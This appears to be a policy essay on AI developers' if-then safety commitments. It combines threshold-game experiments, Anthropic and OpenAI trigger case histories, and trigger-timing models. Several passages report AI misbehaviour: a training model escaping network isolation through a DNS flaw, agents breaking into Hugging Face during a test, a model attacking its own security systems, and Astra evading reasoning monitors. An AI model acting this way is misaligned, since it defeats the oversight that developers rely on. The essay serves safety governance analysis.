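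When the danger point was hidden somewhere between 100 and 200, players pledged slightly more chips but bought far fewer. They proposed an average group total of 166 chips and pledged an average of 16 each, but the average group bought 77. Only 18 per cent of players kept their pledges, and a player's pledge was no longer a useful guide to how much they would buy. The hidden danger point still had some effect, since groups with no danger point bought only 49 chips.

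The 2025 experiment shows the same pattern over ten rounds. Proposals, pledges and payments were close together in groups that knew the figure or received the precise warning. In the other groups, players pledged less than they proposed and paid less than they pledged.

Timing also mattered in the 2026 experiment. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether the proposals and pledges announced before rounds one and six predicted each group's total payments, allowing for differences between the treatments. Those announced before round one did not. Each additional token in the average second proposal went with about 0.31 more tokens paid by the group, and each additional token in the second pledges went with about 0.21 more. After the precise warning, however, even the second pledges had no clear relation to payments, perhaps because pledges and totals varied so little between groups.

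The second announcements had an unfair advantage in this comparison because players made them after five rounds, when half of the payments they were supposed to predict had already happened. Some of their accuracy must come from players describing what their group was already doing.

Developers write most if-then commitments while the danger point is still unknown, so these commitments resemble the first pledges. They are more formal than a pledge in an online game, and breaking one may damage a company's reputation, so they may well be better predictors of later behavior. Hurlstone and colleagues recommend that countries submit new climate pledges whenever a precise warning arrives. A similar rule would have each AI developer restate, once a trigger occurs, what it will do and by when. The new promise would probably be a better guide to the company's actions than the old one, but governments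 and rivals would have less time to respond if it was too weak.

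## What developers did when their triggers were reached

If if-then commitments lead to delay, the companies' records should show that they started serious work on safeguards only after a worrying test result, and then had to release the model unprotected or stop and catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reached triggers since 2025. The table shows when they suspected each capability, when they declared it, when the safeguards were ready and what they held back. A dash means the public record is unclear.

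| Model and danger | First suspicion | Declaration | Safeguards | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic), biological and similar weapons | Early 2025, after the previous model | May 2025, as a precaution | Active at launch, some still preliminary | — |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 (OpenAI), biology | June 2025 | July and August 2025, as a precaution | Under way by June 2025 | — |
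| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI), cyber attacks | — | February 2026, as a precaution | Strengthened with each later launch | — |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), cyber attacks | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Partly defined after July, active by 3 September | Some training, the release and the most advanced functions |

### Anthropic's early start

The first case counts most clearly against the delay hypothesis. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model well below its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the model had improved on tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected a successor to approach the threshold soon. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic then decided to give its next top model level 3 protections even if the company had not yet established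 that the model needed them.

Anthropic said it started early because it wanted the protections ready before they were required and expected to need several rounds of improvement. Safeguards usually get better with testing, so a developer gains something by starting early. Anthropic used the time to pay outside experts to attack its new filters while they were protecting the older model. The threshold game has no similar benefit, because €4 is worth the same however much practice the player has had.

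Claude Opus 4 followed in May 2025. It did clearly better on the weapons tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic still could not say whether it had crossed the threshold, but activated level 3 protections as a precaution. *Activating ASL-3 protections* adds that the company may remove them if the model turns out not to need them. Activating them early avoided the delay of waiting for a definite answer. Anthropic reports that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold, so a company that insists on a definite answer would wait longest when it has the least time to act.

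Anthropic's safeguards were extensive but unfinished. It had added more than 100 security controls, but said that its limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights were preliminary. The new filters covered only biological weapons at first. Security staff made up 5.2 per cent of employees, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range that Anthropic had expected to need.

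Anthropic had also narrowed the standard about a week before the launch. Level 3 security no longer had to stop theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called this a minor change. Critics accused it of weakening the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. Nobody outside the company knows whether it could have met the earlier version, but Anthropic had an option that players in the game lack, because a group that is €4 short in round ten can't lower the target to €116.

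### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two capability levels that the company's policy has used since April 2025. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create new ones.

In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI published its preparations. It first gave a model that rating in July. In August it also treated GPT-5 as High, although *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model qualified.

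OpenAI gave its first High rating in cyber security to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In results listed by Anterola and colleagues, the model made ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It finished about 11 steps on average and never completed the attack. The first OpenAI model in their list to complete it was GPT-5.5, in April. On this measure, OpenAI acted about two months before its models could carry out a full attack.

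Neither company waited for proof before applying its safeguards. It is less clear when they started building them. OpenAI's June 2025 announcement shows that it had begun work on the biology safeguards before the first rating, but there is no similar date for the cyber security safeguards.

### Astra and the missing plan

GPT-6 Astra fits the delay hypothesis much better. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

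At this level, OpenAI needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. But it was already developing Astra when the trigger occurred, so it had no warning time for internal work that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements, and had to pause that work.

OpenAI had apparently not specified these safeguards in advance. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the April 2025 version did not yet specify responses to Critical capabilities. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI predicted that stronger models would "require more planning and coordination" to safeguard. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues still listed that version as current. OpenAI may have had unpublished plans, but for 16 months it publicly defined the danger without describing how it would respond.

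Some of the missing work had begun by 7 August, though for another reason. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber security test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Over the following weeks, it defined stronger security requirements and began to put them in place. Because of this accident, OpenAI started work on safeguards a few weeks before its own policy required them.

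By 18 August, OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold, and many projects involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The run resumed on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and its safeguards were sufficient. It declined to tell reporters the general release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and released the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber security work.

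The process took 27 days from suspicion to release. The warning time is best measured from 7 August, when OpenAI first acted on a doubt. Measuring it from the formal declaration would be misleading, because that came near the end, when the company already considered the model safe to release.

OpenAI reports that catching up this way was very expensive and greatly delayed its research. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Accepting this expense and delay shows that the company takes its commitment seriously. However, the pause was only partial, because smaller training runs and tests continued under stricter controls.

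It is harder to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch the requests that Astra does not refuse. In another test, the models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. Sol tried to do so 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

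But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. So one of the main safeguards became less reliable as the models became more capable. OpenAI itself decided that the protections were sufficient, as the framework allows.

### Pauses that followed accidents

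OpenAI had to stop again within weeks. On 20 September, a model in training got limited access to the internet by using a flaw in the settings of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

In August, OpenAI described network controls meant to stop a single compromised program from reaching the internet without permission. Less than five weeks later, a model got around its network isolation. Building the controls in a hurry may have caused this, although careful engineers also make configuration errors. In either case, a documented safeguard may fail the first time a capable model tests it.

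OpenAI made further changes that autumn. It reports in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra and now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for the next stage. IT之家 adds that OpenAI now keeps its training environments for frontier models off the live internet and has built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

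Both pauses with a published length, two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September, followed accidents. The Critical trigger prolonged some restrictions on Astra, but the company seems to have responded faster to a visible failure than to its own policy. That would be bad news for if-then commitments, which are meant to make developers act before anything goes wrong. The pattern may also be a coincidence, since the July accident and the Astra tests came only weeks apart.

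OpenAI handled its next Critical rating more smoothly. On 5 November, it gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find security flaws and show how attackers could use them. By then the company had an access tier for authorised security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix. Holding the model back entirely would also have delayed those repairs.

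### When only one company has a trigger

A developer can also avoid reaching a trigger by never defining one. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that advanced cyber attacks could pose serious risks, but left both the capability threshold and the safeguards undecided. It dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, without defining either.

Anterola and colleagues describe how the two companies' policies applied in April 2026, when both introduced models that could complete the simulated network attack. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, published its test results and applied deployment safeguards, including a trusted access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but it triggered no procedure under Anthropic's policy because that policy had no cyber threshold.

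| | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 22 | 22 |
| Full attacks completed, out of 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Formal cyber trigger | Yes | No |

Anterola and colleagues consider Mythos Preview the substantially stronger model. The simulated attack is weak evidence for this, because two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 17 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview completed only three attacks in an earlier evaluation. Its results in developing exploits are better evidence. The comparison depends only on both models being able to do what no model before 2026 had done.

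The contrast may also look sharper than it was. OpenAI had treated a model as High since February, so some of its safeguards probably predated GPT-5.5. Anthropic could also restrict a model without a trigger that required it to, but outsiders could not have predicted those restrictions or held the company to them.

To prevent such gaps, Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum trigger for every company. A model would need stronger safeguards as soon as it completed the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Every company would use the same test setup, a number of attempts fixed in advance, and a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Higher triggers would apply to more dangerous abilities. Both April models would have reached the minimum trigger.

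Anterola and colleagues want the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero before the trigger is set off. This floor is meant to keep the decision from depending on one lucky attempt, but with the kind of interval they chose, a single success is always enough to meet it. In ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would set off the trigger 40 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 20 per cent would not set it off 11 per cent of the time. More attempts would make the test much less likely to miss a dangerous model.

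The fixed budget is also a compromise, because success rates keep rising as models get more tokens. An attacker who uses more tokens than the test allowed could succeed with a model that scored zero. Nobody can enforce the floor yet, either. California's frontier AI law, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but sets no shared minimum.

Having a threshold does not settle when it applies. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's trigger is a model that can "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company concedes that, on a literal reading, many models already give significant help. Anthropic said this reading did not match the risks it had in mind, judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and expected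 to revise the wording.

In earlier trials with experts, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. For Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so these differences may be noise. A vague trigger leaves a company arguing about its wording, but even a precise one can leave it arguing about differences of a few hundredths.

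### What remains of the promise

Version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's unconditional pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the pledge, the company publishes roadmaps with dated goals for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by a company with no lead would do little to postpone the danger and would leave the frontier to rivals who might be less careful. Anterola and colleagues quote the company as calling safety "a collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on what several developers do. A player in a threshold game reasons in much the same way when they stop contributing because the rest of the group won't reach the target.

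The argument is reasonable for one company. But if every company pauses only when it has a significant lead, at most one will pause at any time, and none will pause in a close race, when racing leaves the least time for safeguards.

Critics mostly object that Anthropic changed its promise. Some recall Anthropic employees presenting the policy as binding whatever other companies did, and argue that Anthropic should have said from the start if the commitment was conditional. Karnofsky answers that his own writing on if-then commitments generally discussed escape clauses, and that he expected the benefits to come more through regulation than through voluntary pauses. His 2024 paper does discuss escape clauses. But rivals and governments can know what to expect from an escape clause only if the company publishes it in advance.

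The roadmaps may reduce delay more than the pledge did, because a dated goal falls due whether or not the capability has appeared. But Anthropic sets the dates and can change them.

Anthropic had already revised another promise as it approached a threshold. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, reported that Anthropic activated level 3 without first defining level 4 and its warning-sign tests, although it had promised in 2023 to do so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for level 4. Lovely accepted that the thresholds were defined but found no detailed warning-sign tests. The current policy also left the level 4 safeguards to be described in a later update.

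OpenAI's early policy was also stricter on paper. Under the December 2023 trial version, OpenAI could continue developing only models that it rated "high" or below after taking safeguards into account. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change. OpenAI also assesses marginal risk, the danger its model adds to what is already available.

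Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. It works badly over a series of releases. If companies take turns to release models, and each accepts up to 10 per cent more risk than the market already contains, eight releases can more than double the risk without any one of them looking reckless.

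Several companies measure risk against their competitors in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by the non-profit SaferAI, warns that the practice could weaken standards across the industry. SaferAI graded 12 company frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so every company could improve its score substantially using methods already found in the frameworks.

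The assessment also found signs that companies were postponing decisions. They tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, and many reserve the right to decide at the time whether to pause. Some had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. The assessment graded only documents, though, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. SaferAI also acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

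### Delay, competition or honest revision

The best explanation for what happened to the plans is that the companies delayed work on dangers that still seemed distant. OpenAI had not specified its Critical safeguards when it needed them. Anthropic activated level 3 without the promised tests for level 4, and never settled its cyber threshold.

The safeguards were late less often. Anthropic outlined its level 3 protections in 2023 and began applying them before it knew they were necessary. OpenAI had not published a description of its safeguards for the Critical level, and it defined much of what it needed within weeks. Companies may prepare earlier when they have already written down what they must build, but two cases can't establish that, and the companies, dangers and costs all differed. Anthropic expected its filters to add only moderately to computing costs, whereas OpenAI had to rebuild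 its research systems and stop some of its training.

Competition explains the escape clauses, which refer to rivals directly. It may also have affected testing. Lovely cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days by April 2025. Lovely also cites a senior safety researcher at a leading company who expected voluntary rules to give way to competitive pressure as AI approached human level. But competition does not easily explain why Anthropic started early or why OpenAI delayed its most capable model in August 2026 despite strong commercial reasons to hurry.

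Developers also had some good reasons to revise their policies. The first policies were guesses about models that did not exist yet, and some of the wording turned out to be too vague to apply. A company that had to follow every early guess would waste effort on the wrong dangers. But if developers revised their policies only because they had learned more, one would expect them to tighten the rules about as often as they loosened them, and to do so at any time. OpenAI's record is mixed, since it added monitoring requirements and safety cases in 2026. Anthropic's change to the insider rule is harder to see as a routine improvement, because it came about a week before the company had to meet the standard.

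The record is also biased because nearly all of it comes from the companies, which choose what to publish and judge their own compliance. A developer that missed a trigger, or noticed one and decided not to look further, would leave little evidence.

The explanations can also combine. A company that puts off planning may reach a threshold without the safeguards it promised. It can then pause, release the model anyway or change the promise. Competition makes pausing a bigger setback, and vague wording in an early policy gives the company an honest reason to revise it. OpenAI paused parts of its work in 2026 and suffered a heavy setback. Anthropic had avoided most of this kind of setback in 2025 by starting its preparations with the previous model.

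## How early a trigger has to be

A developer that follows a written rule has to set its trigger well below the dangerous level to start work as early as Anthropic did in 2025. The size of the gap depends on how long the safeguards take and how fast models improve.

### The timing condition

A model can have an ability for months before anyone tests for it. It is therefore safest to count the warning time from the moment a model first reaches the trigger level, whether or not anybody has noticed. To be ready without pausing, a developer needs

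warning time ≥ lead time + gap between tests + time to interpret the results.

A trigger has to be early enough to allow for the whole gap between tests, because a model may reach the trigger level the day after a test. If the warning time is too short, the developer can keep its promise only by pausing for at least as long as the shortfall.

Suppose the safeguards take 12 months to build, and a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks of a certain length. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, there are three doublings in those 12 months, so the trigger has to be at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the length doubles every 89 days, there are 4.1 doublings in a year, and the trigger has to be at about one seventeenth. In general,

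trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(warning time needed ÷ doubling time).

Those figures don't include time for testing. If the developer tests every three months and takes a month to interpret the results, it needs 16 months of warning. With a four-month doubling time, that puts the trigger at one sixteenth. If the developer had set it at one quarter, it would get eight months of warning and would have to pause for the other eight.

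The doubling times come from METR (2026), which measures a model's time horizon, the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. The table applies METR's three doubling-time estimates to a hypothetical danger that begins at a time horizon of 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work.

| Doubling time | Period | Trigger if only the 12-month lead time counts | Trigger with four more months for testing |
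|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | since 2019 | about 1/4 (44 hours) | about 1/6 (29 hours) |
| 131 days | since 2023 | about 1/7 (23 hours) | about 1/13 (12 hours) |
| 89 days | since 2024 | about 1/17 (9 hours) | about 1/44 (3.6 hours) |

Claude Opus 4.5 already had an estimated time horizon of more than five hours in METR's January figures. On the fastest trend, a developer that adopted this rule today would be past the trigger and have to start work immediately.

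How quickly the fractions shrink matters more than their exact values. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and METR expects time horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously. Nobody has a comparable scale for advice on biological weapons, so a developer would have to guess how many months separate a test result from the danger.

### Which doubling time to use

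METR's estimates are uncertain even for software. Its 95 per cent interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which would put the trigger for a 12-month lead time between one eleventh and one fifth of the dangerous level. METR had estimated 165 days for the same period before it changed its task set. It also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing these figures.

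Progress may have sped up since then. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that share very uncertain.

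If progress speeds up after the trigger, the developer gets less warning. A developer that expected 12 months would get six if progress became twice as fast, and four if it became three times as fast. With an assumed doubling time of four months, 12 months of warning takes three doublings. At twice the speed it would take six, so the trigger would have to be at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level.

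AI may also help developers build safeguards faster, which would shorten the lead time. It probably helps more with writing software than with hiring security staff or completing outside experts' tests, so the lead time may not shrink as much as the warning time.

METR says that its measure of Anthropic's progress favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it does, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

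Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that forecasts based on such tests greatly overestimate what models can do in real research. Naam reports that between June and October, the length of the internal tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If the relevant ability doubled only every eight months, a trigger would have to be set at about one third of the dangerous level to give 12 months of lead time.

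Naam's objection is strongest for dangers that involve long, messy projects. It is weaker for cyber attacks, where a program can often check whether an attack worked, much as one does in METR's tests. A developer could reasonably use a slower trend for some capabilities than for others, but would need data on the dangerous task itself.

### When tests run out or read too low

A trigger is useful only if tests can detect when a model reaches it. METR warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. METR therefore could not reliably tell whether a model had reached a trigger at 44 hours. A trigger at 12 hours is safer and easier to measure.

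Even there the uncertainty is large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer allowing for the upper end would need another two and a half doublings of margin. At a doubling time of 131 days, that is almost 11 months, nearly as long as the lead time in the example.

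Tests can also underestimate a model because of how the testers run it. METR gave five models the same tasks in two software frameworks, and two of the models scored significantly higher in the older one. OpenAI's o3, one of the two, had an estimated time horizon of 94 minutes in the older framework and 78 in the newer, a difference of about five weeks of progress at the 131-day rate. Changing the tasks can have a larger effect. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR moved to its new tasks and framework, a difference of almost three months of progress.

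Capabilities also rise in jumps as new models are released. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, more than doubled it. Models could therefore go from below the trigger to well above it between one test and the next.

Forecasts do not remove the problem. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave only a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By 5 March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. A developer that planned its safeguards around them would have started too late.

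Interpreting results also takes significant time. The runs to measure a model's time horizon should take METR about a day, but the whole measurement takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks down and people have to check whether the model cheated. METR also doesn't measure every notable model. Its investigation of Anthropic took 85 days from start to publication on 5 November, almost as long as time horizons take to double on the fastest of METR's trends.

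That investigation also left open whether Anthropic had already passed its own trigger. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. If she is right, Anthropic crossed it some time before outsiders could establish that it had. Measurement may become even slower, because the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

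Sixteen months of warning is four doublings at a four-month doubling time. Adding two and a half doublings for measurement error puts the trigger at about one ninetieth of the dangerous level, which is less than two hours for the imaginary 160-hour danger. A trigger that low is hardly different from a decision to start work immediately.

### What makes players pay early

Setting an early trigger does not give a developer a reason to act on it. But when Wicker varied how much payments were worth in the threshold game, players paid earlier if early payments achieved more.

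In Wicker's second treatment, called Step, each payment counted for 1.5 times its value in the first three rounds, its full value in the middle three and half its value in the last three. The other rules and the number of groups were the same as in the Linear treatment.

| | Linear | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Average first payment | 1.85 units | 2.63 units |
| Players who paid nothing in round one | 9% | 2% |
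| Group payments in rounds 1–3 | 27.7 units | 38.4 units |
| Group payments in rounds 7–9 | 25.8 units | 16.1 units |
| Groups that reached the target | 53% | 63% |
| Average earnings per player | 13.07 units | 14.91 units |

The shift towards early payment is clear. The difference in success could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26), but players in the Step treatment earned significantly more. Earnings depended partly on luck, since members of failed groups had a 30 per cent chance of keeping their savings. Wicker also calculates expected earnings, but the draft appears to use a 70 per cent chance of keeping savings instead of 30. With 30 per cent, its figures imply expected earnings of about 15.2 units in Step and 12.5 in Linear, an even larger advantage for Step.

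Players still kept less than they could have. The cheapest way to succeed in Step was for everyone to pay 4 units in each of the first three rounds and nothing afterwards. This would have left each player with 24 units instead of the 18 they kept by paying 2 a round. In the first three rounds, groups paid 38 of the 60 units this plan required.

Step also made it harder for a group to recover from a late start. In the last three rounds, five players could add at most 30 units towards the target in Step, compared with 60 in Linear. A group that had paid nothing in the first three rounds therefore had to contribute the maximum to reach the target in Step, whereas in Linear it could fall 30 units short of the maximum and still reach it.

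This may be why some groups still failed narrowly. Based on the average and standard error that Wicker reports for Step, its 11 failing groups reached at least 83 of the 90 units on average, while the failing Linear groups reached about 70 at most. Fewer groups seem to have given up, but those that fell slightly behind found it harder to catch up.

Abou Chakra and Traulsen obtained a similar shift in their simulations by adding interest to the common account. Players then made most of their payments in the first half of the game, regardless of group size. Because players could pay only whole units, interest made a difference only when the rate was high enough for a smaller early payment to replace a larger late one.

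Early payment was less stable, though. Players who paid less could become more common and disrupt the cooperation, probably because early payers had stopped waiting, and waiting had forced everyone else to contribute. This suggests that a reward for developers' early safety work needs a way to check that the work is real. A regulator could, for example, review a model sooner if its developer had already shown that the safeguards worked.

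Players can also have reason to pay early if the loss may come before the game ends. In *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, Abou Chakra and colleagues simulated games, mostly between two players, in which a loss could occur in every round, only in the first, only in the last, or in one round at random. Each payment reduced the risk in all later rounds.

Whether a player can safely wait depends on when the loss can come. Suppose a player has €100, faces a 50 per cent risk of losing everything, and can remove that risk by paying €40. If the risk applies only in the second of two rounds, the player ends with €60 whether they pay in round one or round two. If it applies in each round, paying in round one leaves €60, but waiting until round two leaves only €30 on average. If it applies in just one round, picked at random, waiting leaves €45 on average.

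In the simulations, waiting did best only when players knew the date of the loss and enough payments could remove nearly all the risk. Repeated losses led players to pay early even when each loss took only part of their money. The result for a single loss at an unknown time is less clear, because the main text recommends acting quickly but a caption describes the pattern as similar to the one for a loss in the last round. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues supports the main text, since real players paid earlier when they did not know when the game would end.

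AI developers face both kinds of uncertainty. They do not know when a catastrophe might happen, and smaller accidents can harm them before then. Safeguards that also prevent those accidents therefore start to benefit developers immediately.

It is still unclear how groups behave when the price of contributing falls over time. Liang (2026) registered an experiment on this in July, titled *When delaying action becomes attractive*. Groups of four must buy 40 tokens over ten rounds or face a 70 per cent chance of losing their remaining money. Each player starts with £10 and can buy up to two tokens a round. In half of the 120 planned groups, a token always costs £0.50. In the others, the price falls from £0.85 in round one to £0.40 in round ten.

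The cheapest way to reach the target costs £20 per group in both conditions, but when the price falls, a group can reach it for £20 only if nobody buys anything for five rounds and everyone then buys the maximum in each of the last five. A player who buys one token a round pays £6.25 instead of £5. The experiment therefore tests whether people will give up all room for error to save £1.25 each.

The trial runs until June 2027 and has no published results yet. It is large enough to detect a difference in success rates of about 22 percentage points, so it could miss a smaller but important effect. The comparison will be useful for AI because developers often have the same reason to wait.

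### Building the margin into a policy

Some company policies already include a margin. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also accounts for better training methods. It aimed to set the tests to flag a model while its effective compute was still one-sixth of the dangerous level. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework also called for early warning tests with a safety buffer.

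Anthropic's sixfold margin in effective compute was only somewhat larger than the fourfold gap between its tests. If a model reached the trigger just after one test, effective compute could grow fourfold before the next, leaving only a further 1.5-fold increase before the danger. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that increase would take about two months. The margin therefore covered the delay in testing but very little of a long lead time, so keeping the promise depended on starting early or pausing.

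The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, asks developers to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. They must also estimate when their models will reach a higher risk tier. If they published the lead time for their safeguards with that estimate, outsiders could check whether the timing condition held.

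Someone also has to choose which capability to test for. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) suggests six "tripwire capabilities", including advising a non-expert on a biological or chemical weapon, finding new software vulnerabilities much faster, and automating AI research. To qualify, a capability must be plausible fairly soon and threaten enormous damage. As a guide, he looks for a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.

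Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For a weapons tripwire, the test might be whether the model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes could still lack the dangerous capability, but nobody would have a practical way to find out, so he would have the developer act as if the model had it.

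By the time a model passes a limit eval, the warning time may be close to zero. A limit eval is therefore a poor trigger for a year of work, though it is a good way to decide whether a developer may release a model. An easier test works better as a trigger, as long as a model would have to pass it before it could pass the limit eval. Karnofsky recommends such tests because a model's failure on them is reassuring. They can also serve as the early trigger, because a pass removes that reassurance while there is still time to prepare.

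Karnofsky would reserve if-then commitments for safeguards that are expensive or need long preparation, such as protecting a model's weights against well-resourced thieves. He argues that developers can adopt quick, cheap measures as soon as the risk is even somewhat plausible.

Some of these measures have no known lead time. In 2024, Karnofsky wrote that reliably preventing users from tricking models into dangerous answers was an unsolved problem, with no guarantee of a solution by a particular date. A developer cannot use the timing condition to set a trigger for a safeguard like that, because no margin is certain to be long enough. The developer has to begin the research now and be ready to pause if it fails.

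For ordinary engineering work, preparing in advance is often easier than setting the trigger earlier. If the developer in the first example completes eight of the 12 months of work before any trigger, four months of work remain. With another four months for testing, it needs eight months of warning instead of 16, so the trigger can be at a quarter of the dangerous level instead of a sixteenth. The developer can hire staff, choose suppliers and test its filters on existing models without knowing exactly when the capability will arrive.

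The developer may still lack a good enough reason to do this work. Hurlstone and colleagues concluded from their experiments with midway warnings that negotiators should not rely only on fear of a danger point. They recommend designing climate treaties so that cooperation becomes a coordination problem, in which each country wants to do its part if the others do theirs. A similar agreement among AI developers could make early preparation a condition of something they all want, such as access to one another's research on safeguards.

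### The case for waiting longer

The most obvious objection to early triggers is that many will be false alarms. Progress may slow before a model becomes dangerous, or the test may measure the wrong ability. The lower the trigger, the more often a developer will build safeguards it turns out not to need.

Whether this matters depends on the cost of being late. Suppose the safeguards cost 100 and there is a 40 per cent chance that the capability will appear. A developer that starts early always spends 100. One that waits spends 100 only if the capability appears, but then also has to pause while it builds them. Starting early is cheaper on average if the pause would cost more than 150. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the pause would have to cost more than 900.

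This calculation assumes that the late developer pauses. If it releases the model anyway, the comparison has to include the harm to other people. The calculation also treats the whole cost as wasted after a false alarm, which overstates the loss for work that also serves the business, such as security.

Waiting can also produce better safeguards, because a developer that acts early may prepare for the wrong attack and spend a year on filters that attackers never need to bypass. Waiting might even reduce the danger. In Karnofsky's example, a model makes fraud easier, but early incidents may lead banks to improve their fraud detection before criminals can do much damage.

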